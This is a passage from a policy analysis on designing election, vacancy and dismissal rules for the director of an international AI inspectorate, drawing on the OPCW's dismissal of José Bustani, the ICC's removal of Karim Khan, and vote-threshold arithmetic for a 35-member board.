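The majority has less reason to hold out if waiting hurts it too. Suppose the 18 members value their own candidate at ten points and a compromise candidate at seven, and lose *c* points for each week without a director. With ten weekly ballots to go, holding out is worth 10 − 10*c*, which beats the compromise only if *c* is below 0.3. If they lose half a point a week, holding out is worth five, so they should compromise. But if talks continue until only five weeks remain, holding out is worth 7.5, so they should refuse. The minority therefore has to make its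 offer early, and it has good reason to, because it will soon lose its bargaining power. Under a permanent two-thirds rule, any 12 members could wait just as long as the majority.

A falling threshold therefore works best if the drop comes late and delay hurts everyone. Ballots held while the old director is still in office do almost no harm, so the countdown to the lower threshold should start only when the term ends. The drop can also be smaller. Going from two-thirds to three-fifths on a board of 35 lowers the requirement from 24 votes to 21, which stops a group of 12 to 14 from blocking a candidate but still lets a minority of 15 do so.

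The 2007 conclave rule prevents a majority from winning by waiting for the threshold to fall, but it doesn't guarantee a result, since two finalists could split the votes 60 to 40 indefinitely. A rule that guarantees a result must eventually let fewer than two-thirds of the board decide, or leave the choice to chance or to somebody outside the board.

### Who gains if nobody wins?

A state will block a candidate if it prefers what happens when nobody is elected. Suppose an AI power wants fewer inspections and rates a friendly director at ten points, an empty post at eight, a neutral director at five and a strict director at one. It will block the neutral candidate if a failed election leaves the post empty, but accept the same candidate if a strict incumbent would otherwise stay on. If a friendly incumbent would stay on, it will block any less friendly candidate.

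Keeping the incumbent until members agree on a successor avoids a vacancy but gives an advantage to states that want the incumbent to stay. On a board of 35 with a two-thirds rule, a director would need 24 votes to win another term but could stay in office if 12 members voted against every rival. An incumbent stayed on without a two-thirds majority at the African Union in January 2012, when neither of two candidates for Chairperson reached that threshold. The African Union's *Decision on the Elections of Members of the Commission* suspended the vote and extended the terms of the current members until the next regular session. The incumbent, Jean Ping of Gabon, was one of the two candidates, and he kept the job for another six months before losing in July.

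An incumbent who stays in office also removes the urgency of choosing a successor. Trygve Lie announced his resignation as UN Secretary-General in November 1952, when the foreign ministers of all five permanent Security Council members were present. He hoped they would quickly agree on a successor, but they took five months (Donaldson 2023, *The appointment of the UN Secretary-General and other executive heads*).

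A deputy who takes over automatically can thwart both kinds of blocker, but only if the deputy has real powers. The UN gave U Thant the title of acting Secretary-General in 1961, and Donaldson notes that Thant legally had the same authority as any other Secretary-General. If an acting director may only perform "routine functions", as at two OSCE offices in 2020, a state under investigation gets most of the benefits of a vacancy.

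### Vacancy clauses compared

| Organisation | Who takes over | Do members have to agree? | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | The deputy; if that post is empty too, the most senior commissioner | No | The deputy's allies may gain from a deadlock |
| IMF | The First Deputy Managing Director | No | By custom, always an American |
| WTO | A deputy chosen by the General Council | Yes, by consensus | One member can block the choice |
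| UN | The deputy, while the Secretary-General's term lasts | No | The deputy's term ends with the Secretary-General's |
| IAEA and OPCW | The founding treaties name nobody | Unclear | Members have to improvise |

The WTO's clause failed in July 2020 because members disagreed about which deputy to choose. China, Venezuela and Cuba opposed the American, Alan Wolff, and the European Union preferred the German, Karl Brauner, according to ThePrint. The United States offered to let the two alternate monthly, but that failed too. A treaty that requires members to choose a stand-in creates a second appointment they can disagree about.

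The UN's arrangement works much better for a death or illness than for a deadlock. Donaldson argues that the deputy could reasonably take over if the post fell vacant mid-term, but the deputy's own term may not outlast the Secretary-General's. If the Security Council has chosen nobody by 31 December 2026, the mandate of the deputy, Amina Mohammed, will end with Guterres's. ABC News reports that some diplomats expect that one of the under-secretaries-general could serve as caretaker.

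The AU's clause is the most useful model because it names a second stand-in and needs no vote. It also makes the deputy's post more valuable. In the 2025 election for deputy, Algeria's candidate needed seven ballots to beat Morocco's and finished with 33 votes and 13 abstentions, almost exactly the same result as Youssouf's.

### A timetable for an AI inspectorate

A board can combine several of these devices. For example, a board of 35 might have to replace a director whose four-year term ends on 31 December 2031. Members vote yes or no on every candidate, and if several get enough yes votes, the one with the most wins.

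| Date | What happens | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February to 31 March 2031 | Governments nominate candidates | None |
| June 2031 | Three weekly ballots; after each, the candidate with the most no votes drops out | Two-thirds of votes cast, and at least 18 yes votes |
| 15 July to 15 September 2031 | Nominations reopen, and earlier candidates may return | None |
| October 2031 | Three more weekly ballots | As in June |
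| 1 January 2032 | The director leaves, and the deputy becomes acting director with full powers | None |
| From 1 July 2032 | Monthly ballots | Three-fifths of votes cast, and at least 18 yes votes |
| 1 January 2033 | If the post is still unfilled, the longest-serving head of division replaces the deputy | None |

The treaty fixes the ballot dates, so no member can delay a vote by disputing the agenda. Every candidate for director runs with a named deputy from another country, and the board votes on the pair, so it chooses the stand-in when it chooses the director. The deputy's mandate lasts until a new pair takes office, which avoids the UN's problem. An acting director cannot be a candidate. There is no earlier deputy at the first election, so the treaty has to name an acting director before governments sign it.

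Suppose an AI power wants delay and has 11 reliable allies. If the other 23 members support a candidate, the vote is 23 to 12, or 65.7%, and the candidate fails in June and again in October. If the 12 stayed away, the other 23 could elect the candidate with 18 votes, so the 12 have to attend and vote no each time. In January an acting director takes office, with the power to order inspections and send findings to the board, and in July 2032 the same 23 votes are enough to win. The blocking group has delayed the election by about a year, but the inspectorate has had a head throughout. An AI power that foresees this has a reason to bargain in October.

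A member with 14 allies could keep blocking the election after the threshold falls in July, though it would still face one acting director after another. Another risk is that 21 members who want a friendly director could wait for the lower threshold. The treaty can discourage this by ending the new term on 31 December 2035, however late the election takes place. Waiting until July would then shorten their director's term by six months, which a patient bloc might well accept.

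The timetable is weakest when the deputy is a friend of the AI power. The power's 12 votes would then keep the deputy in charge until July 2032, and 15 votes would do so until the end of that year. Members would have to examine the deputy as closely as the director when they vote on the pair, four years before the deputy might take over.

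## How many votes should it take to dismiss a director?

In April 2002 the members of the OPCW dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, about three years before his term was due to end. The United States had asked for his removal, and 48 of the organisation's 145 members voted for it.

### Bustani and Washington

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. The OPCW's *Renewal of the Appointment of the Director-General* (2000) records that members renewed his appointment by acclamation on 19 May 2000, almost a year before his first term was due to end on 12 May 2001. Bustani later wrote to Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, that the early renewal had been an American initiative. He circulated this letter in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) before the vote on his dismissal. In May 2001 the American representative was still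 publicly thanking him for his "tireless work".

A US official said that Bustani's performance had steadily declined, and that his attempt to remove his deputy, John Gee of Australia, was the last straw. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) summarises the other American complaints. The United States blamed his financial management for a crisis that left the OPCW able to carry out only 55% of the year's planned inspections. It also said he had threatened punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him, and had offered OPCW inspectors for work in Iraq over members' objections.

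Bustani replied that the United States had imposed too small a budget and owed €1.6 million. He added that officials nominated by Washington had run the OPCW's finances from the start and that auditors had found no mismanagement. He believed his real offence was treating all members alike. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he says that he insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country, and that one member had tried and failed to make him hand over every inspection report. He also thought Washington disliked his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. An unnamed State Department official called that explanation "silly", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

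Outside experts were divided. Trevor Findlay, who ran the London verification research centre VERTIC, thought the American campaign was clumsy but that the OPCW's management and openness needed much improvement. Douglas Scott, president of a Canadian disarmament group, found no legal grounds for dismissal among some thirty American complaints. Both may have been right, because a director can manage an organisation badly and also annoy a great power by inspecting it properly. Bustani asked for an independent inquiry, but the United States refused, so members had no neutral finding to rely on. The head of a new AI inspectorate could be attacked in the same way, since anyone building an organisation on a tight budget makes some management mistakes.

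### Two votes under two rules

In March 2002 the United States put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against, 18 abstained and one was absent. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. Under a two-thirds rule that counted only votes for and against, it would have passed with 77%. The Council had no power to dismiss Bustani, but losing the vote would have made it harder for him to refuse to resign.

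The United States then turned to the assembly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can call a special session if one-third of the members support the request. In 2002, one-third was 49 states, one more than eventually voted to dismiss the director.

The Convention has no dismissal clause, so it was unclear what majority a dismissal needed, or whether members could dismiss a Director-General at all. The OPCW's Legal Adviser had concluded in March that they could not, because the treaty fixes a four-year term and protects the Director-General's independence, and members could have declined to renew Bustani's appointment in 2000. Bustani forwarded this opinion to members in a *Note by the Director-General* (2002). The Legal Adviser worked under Bustani, so the opinion was not entirely neutral. The United States relied on a paragraph that lets the assembly decide any matter within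 the scope of the Convention. Its draft decision, in another OPCW *Note by the Director-General* (2002), dated 19 April, had 24 co-sponsors and gave "lack of confidence" in Bustani as its only ground.

The United States held that a dismissal was like any other matter of substance, so two-thirds of those present and voting could decide it. Bustani's office gave conflicting accounts of the rule. Bustani warned governments that only votes cast would count, so any state that wanted to keep him should vote no instead of abstaining. A week later, on 9 April, his assistant said that two-thirds of all members would have to vote for dismissal. The assembly applied its usual rule, and a tribunal later ruled on whether the dismissal was lawful.

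The vote on 22 April was 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. India, Nigeria and every member of the European Union except France voted for dismissal. France, Argentina and South Africa abstained. Thirteen other states attended the session but don't appear in the roll call, probably because they had fallen behind with their contributions and lost their votes. One of them, Moldova, had co-sponsored the motion.

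The 48 votes were 87% of the 55 votes cast, 49% of the 98 states that voted or abstained, and 33% of the 145 members.

| Rule for dismissal | Yes votes needed | Result with 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | 28 | Dismissed |
| Two-thirds of votes cast (the rule used) | 37 | Dismissed |
| Four-fifths of votes cast | 44 | Dismissed |
| Two-thirds of votes cast, including at least a third of all members | 49 | Stays, by one vote |
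| Simple majority of states taking part, counting abstentions | 50 | Stays, by two votes |
| Two-thirds of states taking part, counting abstentions | 66 | Stays |
| Simple majority of all members | 73 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97 | Stays |
| Consensus | No objections | Stays |

Bustani was dismissed by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. He would have kept his post if abstentions had counted as votes cast, or if 18 of the abstaining states had voted no, because 48 votes to 25 is just under two-thirds. Raising the threshold to four-fifths of the votes cast would not have saved him. The Convention requires the Council's recommendation to appoint a director. If it had also required one to dismiss him, the failure of the March motion would have blocked his dismissal.

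The results that depend on one or two votes mean little, since the United States would have campaigned harder if it had needed more support. It paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Brazilian newspapers reported that Washington had offered to pay other members' arrears in return for votes, which the State Department denied. Several states did pay their arrears in the last days or hours before the vote, which restored their right to vote. Even so, the United States would have found it nearly impossible to win the 49 more votes needed to reach two-thirds of all members.

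### Protecting a bad director

In an assembly, requiring the votes of two-thirds of all members would protect almost any director. In April 2002, 98 states took part and 97 votes were needed, so any two of those states could have saved a director who took bribes. Syria's voting rights were suspended in 2021 by 87 votes, with 34 states abstaining according to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, but two-thirds of all members would have been 129. The 2018 vote that authorised the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks passed by 82 to 24 (al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018)), also far below two-thirds of the membership.

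Counting all members is more practical on a governing board, where nearly everyone attends. The table shows what several rules would mean on a board of 35.

| Rule for dismissal | Votes to dismiss, if all vote | No votes to protect, if all vote | Votes to dismiss, if ten abstain | No votes to protect, if ten abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | 18 | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Simple majority of all members | 18 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
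| Two-thirds of votes cast | 24 | 12 | 17 | 9 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 24 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Consensus | 35 | 1 | 25, with no objection | 1 |

If a simple majority can dismiss the director, the director's job depends on whoever holds a majority on the board at the time. If members elect part of the board every year, a director who was safe one year may be in danger the next without having done anything different. If dismissal takes two-thirds of all members, one-third can protect a bad director, and if it takes consensus, a single supporter can.

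### Should dismissal be harder than appointment?

The best reason to make dismissal harder is that members appoint a director once every four years but can try to dismiss one at any meeting. If a board meets four times a year and a hostile AI power has a 10% chance each time of finding enough votes, it has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in a four-year term. If a higher threshold cuts the chance at each meeting to 1%, the chance over the full term falls to 15%. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, which exaggerates the danger, because a government that refused to support dismissal in March will often refuse again in June.

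The threat of dismissal can also influence a director without a vote. On 5 April 2002, Bustani circulated a paper in which he refused to give special treatment to the largest contributors. The same day, according to the American speech in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, he privately offered to replace his deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if that would make the special session unnecessary. The United States rejected the offer and read it out to the assembly. The account comes from his accusers, though it quotes a document. If it is accurate, Bustani was willing to give the United States the second-highest post to keep his own, even though he had made independence his main defence. A director under similar pressure at an AI inspectorate might offer to soften a report instead, and the other members might never find out.

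On the other side, using the same threshold for appointment and dismissal already makes it much easier to keep the job than to get it. A director who needed 24 votes out of 35 to win needs only 12 to survive a dismissal vote. An AI power that had installed a friend with the help of 23 other members could lose 12 of them and still block a dismissal. Requiring four-fifths of all members for dismissal would let eight members block it instead of 12. Members also know more when they vote on a dismissal, because they can judge the director's record, whereas at the appointment they had to rely on promises.

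The argument about repeated attempts seems stronger when the director is strict, and the argument about protectors seems stronger when the director is captured. Members can't know in advance which kind they will get, so any change to the threshold helps in one case at the expense of the other. Requiring specific grounds for dismissal has less of this trade-off. Scott suggested corruption, disregarding the directions of member states, and exceeding the director's legal powers. A list like that would have ruled out dismissal for "lack of confidence" without making a corrupt director harder to dismiss, although somebody would still have to judge whether the accusations were true.

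Drafters could also require members to elect a successor in the same vote, as Germany's parliament must do to remove a chancellor. In 2002 the OPCW's assembly dismissed Bustani without electing a successor. It asked for one by 10 June, but the Council did not recommend one until 16 July, a delay the Acronym Institute attributes to difficulty in finding candidates. Gee, the deputy whom Bustani had tried to remove, ran the organisation until Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina took office on 25 July. Under the German rule, an AI power could not use a dismissal to create a vacancy. But a corrupt director would stay in charge during the search unless the board could suspend the director first.

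### The IAEA and Rafael Grossi

At the IAEA, dismissing a Director-General probably takes fewer votes than appointing one. The Statute has no dismissal clause, so the Board's default rule of a simple majority of votes cast would probably apply. At a full meeting, 18 members could dismiss a Director-General who needed 24 votes to be elected. If only the quorum of 24 attended, 13 votes would be enough.

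A dismissed Director-General would have some legal grounds to contest the dismissal. The General Conference has to approve the appointment, so its consent might also be necessary to end it. Under the Statute, the Board's regulations govern the dismissal of staff, but it is unclear whether the Director-General, who heads the staff, counts as a staff member. The Board could vote to require a two-thirds majority for dismissals, but a later simple majority might be able to undo that rule, as well as the one for appointments.

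Iran has been the fiercest critic of the current Director-General, Rafael Grossi. In June 2026 its foreign ministry accused him of bias (Dawn's *Tehran accuses IAEA chief of ‘deliberate bias against Iran’* (2026)), and in November its mission in Vienna accused him of a double standard over attacks on nuclear sites (PressTV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026)). An Iranian lawmaker urged his arrest (Iran International's *Iran lawmaker calls Grossi a Mossad agent, urges arrest*). A hardline newspaper said he should be tried and executed, which led Britain, France and Germany to condemn threats against him (Reuters' *Britain, France and Germany condemn ‘threats’ against head of IAEA watchdog*). An online petition, *Reclaiming the IAEA's Integrity*, asks the Board to remove him, but no government appears to have proposed a vote,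 and Iran would have had little hope of finding 18 members to support one.

Iran had other ways to put pressure on the agency. In mid-2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran had stopped cooperating with the IAEA because of Grossi's "destructive" behaviour (The Express Tribune's *Iran lashes out at IAEA chief's conduct* (2025)), but the recent Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites explain the decision at least as well. In September 2026 inspectors still had no access to key facilities, according to The New Indian Express' *IAEA head urges Iran to reengage as western powers seek UN referral* (2026).

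An AI power without the votes to dismiss a director could shut inspectors out of its data centres and blame the director. A low threshold for dismissal might make this tactic more attractive, because the other members could easily dismiss the director to get the inspectors back in.

### Removal without a dismissal vote

A resignation needs no majority, so governments usually try that first. In January 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall Director-General Bustani, although he was not serving as a Brazilian official. On 18 February, by his account, an American diplomat told two members of his staff that he had to leave within 30 days to avoid damage to his reputation. He also said he could have had a "dignified" departure if he had agreed to go. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to try to influence the Director-General's work, but sets no specific penalty.

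How long a director can resist depends partly on how much harm an angry government can do to the organisation. Bustani told members that the American contribution for 2002 was €12 million, half of which had already arrived, and asked whether €6 million was too much to pay for the OPCW's independence. An AI inspectorate could keep a reserve equal to one year's payment from its largest contributor, which would give a threatened director and the other members time to replace the money.

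A state can also wait for the director's term to end and oppose another, as the United States did when it vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali at the UN. Under a two-thirds rule, blocking another term takes only about half as many votes as dismissing the director. Members can also shorten the term, as OSCE members did with the nine-month extensions of December 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA Statute prevent such shortening by fixing the term at four years, and an AI treaty could do the same.

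### One long term or two shorter ones?

A single term would remove the pressure that comes with renewal. At the IAEA, which has no term limit, members have renewed a Director-General's appointment twelve times since 1961. Each renewal gave governments a chance to ask for something in return, though few led to an open fight like the American attempt to block ElBaradei's reappointment in 2005.

But a single term would also make dismissal more important. The OPCW allows only two terms, so after the renewal in 2000 no state could threaten to deny Bustani another one. The US official who spoke to Brugger said Bustani's decline began at about that time. He may have stopped worrying about Washington's approval, or he may have become careless. The United States could now remove him early only by forcing him to resign or by dismissing him. A director with a single term would be in that position from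 the first day.

A longer term also gives a captured director more time in office. An AI power that wants to keep such a director must win 24 of 35 votes again after four years if the body uses two four-year terms. With a single seven-year term, such as Ban Ki-moon proposed for the UN Secretary-General, it needs only 12 votes to block any attempt at dismissal. Drafters who want a single term could limit the damage by making it five years, or by letting a smaller majority dismiss a director on proven grounds.

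Neither arrangement deals with a director's hopes for another job. A UN resolution asks officials who run for Secretary-General to "consider" suspending their work to avoid conflicts of interest. Rebeca Grynspan suspended hers and Grossi did not, according to PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026). Grossi says in PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) that he seriously considered it but had to continue because of his responsibilities. Iran's UN ambassador argued that Grossi's failure to condemn the attacks on Iranian sites undermined confidence that he could act without "fear of powerful states", according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (2025). Grossi may have had good reasons for what he said about the attacks, but he was also seeking a post for which the United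 States could veto him.

An inspectorate's treaty could require a director to hand over to the deputy as soon as they accept a nomination for another international post. It could also bar former directors from such posts for two years, though that would put off some ambitious candidates. An AI power could still offer a director a well-paid job with one of its AI companies, so the ban would have to cover those jobs too.

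## Could a court decide on dismissal instead of the member states?

If a treaty allows dismissal only for corruption or other specific offences, somebody has to judge whether the director committed one. If governments vote on that question, they can still vote according to their own interests. Judges could review a dismissal afterwards, take the decision themselves, or examine the evidence before the member states vote. Existing organisations have tried all three.

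### José Bustani's case against the OPCW

OPCW members dismissed Bustani in April 2002. Three months later, he complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal ruled in his favour in July 2003.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* sets out why the OPCW thought the tribunal could not hear the case. Only "staff members" could appeal, and the OPCW argued that its Director-General, Bustani, was not one because staff work under the Director-General's authority. It called his dismissal a political decision by its highest body. It noted that UNESCO had written the tribunal's jurisdiction into its own head's contract in 1999, which the OPCW had never done. It also argued that staff had to go to an internal Appeals Council first, which Bustani had not done.

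The tribunal rejected all four objections. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the Director-General, inspectors and other staff to take instructions from governments, so the Director-General was an international civil servant like the rest. Ending a civil servant's appointment early was an administrative decision even if the reasons were political. UNESCO's clause had removed a doubt, but the lack of one elsewhere did not take away anyone's right to appeal. An internal appeal made no sense because Bustani had set up the Appeals Council under his own authority and his successor would have had the final say.

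On the dismissal itself, the tribunal accepted that the assembly had met properly and had broad powers. But it found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence" in Bustani, extremely vague. A fixed term would do little to protect the head of an organisation from political pressure if members could end it whenever they liked. The tribunal did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, provided the accused could first put a defence to "an independent and impartial body". Bustani had answered the American charges, but only before the governments that were about to vote on them.

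On this reasoning, the dismissal would still have been unlawful if 97 of the OPCW's 145 members had voted for it instead of 48. A court might decide differently under a treaty that expressly allowed dismissal for loss of confidence, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not mention, but drafters could not rely on that.

The tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal and awarded him the pay he would have earned until May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for the moral injury, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. He did not return to office because he had not asked to, and by then his successor had been in the post for almost a year.

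The OPCW had to pay the award, although the United States had demanded the dismissal. If the money came from the regular budget, the American share of the €50,000 was about €11,000. A sum that small would hardly deter an AI power from removing a director who had found a breach.

Some legal scholars objected that an employment tribunal had reviewed a highly political decision as if it were an ordinary staff matter. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* stresses that the head of an organisation has a second role besides being an employee. The objection has some force, because a director whom most governments distrust may be unable to do the job even if the distrust is unfair. But exempting political decisions from review would be a greater danger for an inspectorate, because members could then dismiss a director over an unwelcome finding and avoid scrutiny by calling the decision political.

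The tribunal also has practical weaknesses. According to the staff union Union Syndicale, it orders no interim relief, has held no oral hearings since 1989 and cannot enforce its judgments. Its cases can also take years. Kanth (2026), in *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute*, reports an award to two WTO deputy heads who lost their jobs soon after Okonjo-Iweala took office in March 2021. A director with a four-year term might therefore not win such a case until after the term would have ended.

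### Removal by the EU's Court of Justice

The European Union lets its highest court remove some senior officials. The rules are in Articles 228 and 247 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and in Article 14 of the 2017 regulation that created the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget.

| Official | Who can ask the court to act | Grounds |
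|---|---|---|
| Member of the European Commission, the EU's executive | The Council of national ministers, by simple majority, or the Commission | No longer meets the conditions for the job, or serious misconduct |
| European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies | The European Parliament | The same |
| European Chief Prosecutor | The Parliament, the Council or the Commission | No longer able to do the job, or serious misconduct |

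A political body can start a case, but only the court can decide it. In the Council, 14 of the 27 governments are enough to bring a commissioner before the court, so a third of them could not block a case against a corrupt one. Even all 27 could not remove an honest commissioner without evidence that convinced the judges.

These powers are almost untested. The court is not known to have dismissed an Ombudsman or a Chief Prosecutor, or to have removed a sitting commissioner for misconduct. In *Commission v Cresson* (2006), it found that Édith Cresson, a former commissioner, had broken her duties by favouring an acquaintance for a job. She had left office in 1999, and the court let her keep her full pension because it considered the finding penalty enough. Accused commissioners tend to resign before a case gets that far, and the Commission's president can require them to. An inspectorate's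 director might have no superior who could require a resignation, and might have more reason to contest dismissal.

The court has, however, protected a sitting official. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, on suspicion of bribery and barred him from his duties. EU law allows a state to remove its central bank governor only on the same two grounds that apply to commissioners, and the governor or the European Central Bank can challenge the removal. Latvia argued that it had only restricted him temporarily. On 26 February 2019 the court ruled that a suspension could put the same pressure on a governor as a dismissal, so it needed the same justification. The judges annulled the suspension because Latvia had not given them enough evidence of serious misconduct.

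A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in 2023. The conviction does not make the 2019 ruling wrong, because the judges had to decide on the evidence Latvia had given them. But a strict test for suspension may keep a guilty person in office for a year or two while investigators collect evidence. Without such a test, a government could suspend an independent official for as long as it liked without proving anything.

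### Karim Khan and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. It has 125 member states, but neither the United States nor China belongs. Under Article 46 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, members can remove the prosecutor for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job. They vote in secret, and removal takes a majority of all members, or 63 votes. The same majority elects the prosecutor to a single nine-year term. Judges are harder to remove, because two-thirds of the other judges must recommend removal before the member states can approve it by a two-thirds majority of all members.

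Karim Khan, a British barrister, became the ICC's prosecutor in 2021. In May 2024 a third party told the court's internal watchdog that he had harassed a woman on his staff. She declined to make a formal complaint, and the watchdog did not investigate. Khan denies any misconduct. After the allegations became public that October, the assembly of member states asked the UN's internal investigators to examine them. Khan went on leave in May 2025, leaving his two deputies in charge, and the UN team delivered a 150-page report in December, according to Mwende (2026) in *Karim Khan ousted as ICC Prosecutor*.

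Six days before the report arrived, members adopted new disciplinary rules. *What next for the International Criminal Court after ouster of its prosecutor?*, from BIICL, a British institute of international law, notes that some lawyers criticised members for applying new rules to a case already under way. The Bureau, a committee of 21 member states, asked three judges from South Africa, Belgium and Jamaica for advice. On 9 March 2026 the judges concluded unanimously that the UN's findings "do not establish misconduct or breach of duty".

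This did not amount to an acquittal. Irish Legal News' *ICC governing body to assess judges’ advice in Karim Khan misconduct case* reports that the judges faced two conflicting accounts and could not determine whether the woman was credible. They could hardly have done so with the instructions they had. FIDH's *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by a group of human rights organisations, explains that the Bureau had told them to classify the facts in the UN report and not to look for facts themselves.

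The two stages also used different standards of proof. According to Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the ICC, UN investigators ask whether there are reasonable grounds to believe misconduct occurred. The judges' panel reportedly required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard the ILO tribunal applies in disciplinary cases. Evidence that meets the investigators' standard can easily fall short of the judges' standard.

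The Bureau voted on 1 April to continue the case anyway, by 15 votes to 4 with 2 abstentions. On 8 June it found serious misconduct, suspended Khan on full pay and referred the case to the assembly. On 24 July, 82 states voted to remove him. The official announcement gave no other figures, but Irish Legal News' *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over sexual misconduct allegations* reports 13 votes against and 15 abstentions, citing Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch.

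The 82 votes were 19 more than the rule required, but two fewer than two-thirds of all members. That was a much larger share of the membership than the third of OPCW members that dismissed Bustani. The United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026) records that the assembly had restored, without objection, the votes of seven states with unpaid contributions. Other governments therefore could not gain votes by paying those states' arrears.

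Lawyers disagree about whether the Bureau could overrule the panel of judges. Laucci argues that the new rules let it do so only when the panel had found some misconduct. FIDH answers that the panel's role was always advisory, and cites an assembly rule that covers disagreement with a finding of no misconduct. *The Bureau's "Serious Misconduct" Bait and Switch* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism, that the Bureau based its finding on conduct nobody had charged or investigated. The assembly's president insists that members respected due process. Outsiders can't settle this, because the UN report and the panel's opinion are both confidential.

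The United States had no vote but put pressure on the ICC throughout. It had sanctioned Khan and other officials over investigations of Israelis and Americans. Judges and prosecutors lost bank accounts and US visas, according to The Journal's *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work*. Laucci writes that the sanctions kept Khan from attending the session that removed him, because it was held in New York. Khan's lawyers linked the accusations to the arrest warrants he had sought for Israeli leaders. FIDH found no public evidence that the staff who reported him were part of a plot. Removing Khan did not relieve the pressure on the ICC, since the United States had also sanctioned both of his deputies and, days before the vote, had announced a campaign to dismantle the court.

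The deputies were still running the office in December 2026. Applications for the post close on 31 January 2027 and the election is due in December 2027, according to the ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*. By then the office will have worked without an elected prosecutor for more than two and a half years.

Khan's lawyers have promised to use every legal avenue, and the obvious one is the ILO tribunal. The Vibes' *Whats next for Karim Khan after ICC ouster* reports that experts doubt whether the tribunal can review a political decision by member states, but the OPCW made that objection in Bustani's case and lost in 2003. Abdul Koroma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote before the removal that Khan's prospects on appeal were considerable, according to an article republished by the Lemkin Institute. Khan's removal followed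 much more of a procedure than Bustani's, with a specific accusation and an outside investigation. But the independent judges who examined his case did not find against him, and governments then overruled them.

### Time, judges and obedience

Most of the delay in Khan's case came from the investigation and the wait before it. Nobody investigated for six months, and the UN investigation then took more than a year. The panel of judges took about 88 days, and the member states took another 137 to reach a vote. An inspectorate would save more time by deciding in advance who investigates the director, and by when, than by hurrying its judges.

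Choosing the judges is harder, because if the board appoints them after an accusation, an AI power with a majority on the board can pick people likely to agree with it. Members could instead elect a standing list of twelve judges before any case arises and draw each panel from it by lot. If four of the twelve would always favour one AI power, they would have a majority on 24% of panels of three and 15% of panels of five. An AI power might also block elections to the list, as the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Judges should therefore stay in office until members elect their replacements, and the president of the International Court of Justice could fill any seat left empty for three months.

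Governments might also ignore the court's ruling. A ruling that removes a captured director is fairly easy to carry out, because the inspectorate's staff can stop taking that person's orders even if the AI power objects. A ruling that clears a director is harder to enforce, since the AI power can still refuse visas and keep inspectors out of its data centres. It could also punish the judges, as the United States has punished judges at the ICC.

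Courts are least useful against a director who is incompetent but has committed no misconduct. Hiring weak inspectors and losing control of the budget are not offences, and judges have no special skill in assessing managers. The EU deals with this by having a political route to removal as well as a judicial one. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, without proving misconduct, if the motion wins two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of all members.

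An inspectorate could allow one such vote per term, after an outside review of the director's performance. Removal would require the votes of two-thirds of all board members, and the director would receive full pay until the term ended. The ILO tribunal might still object. The vote would also give an AI power with 24 allies on a board of 35 a legal way to remove a strict director for being "inefficient". With a four-year term, members may do better to tolerate a poor manager and then decline to renew the appointment, although AI can change a lot in four years.

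### A clause for an AI inspectorate

Laucci proposes that an independent judicial or disciplinary panel should decide on guilt and the member states only on the penalty. In an inspectorate that required a two-thirds vote for the penalty, an AI power with 12 of the 35 votes could block a guilty director's removal. The clause below makes removal automatic once the panel finds the director guilty.

| Element | Rule |
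|---|---|
| Grounds | Taking instructions or benefits from a government or AI company; hiding, altering or deliberately delaying a finding; serious personal misconduct; lasting inability to work |
| Who can apply | Any seven of the 35 board members, or the inspectorate's independent auditor |
| Panel | Five judges, drawn by lot from a standing list of twelve with no citizens of an AI power |
| Procedure | Investigators who answer to the panel report within 90 days; the panel hears the witnesses itself, outside the AI powers' territory, and rules within another 60 |
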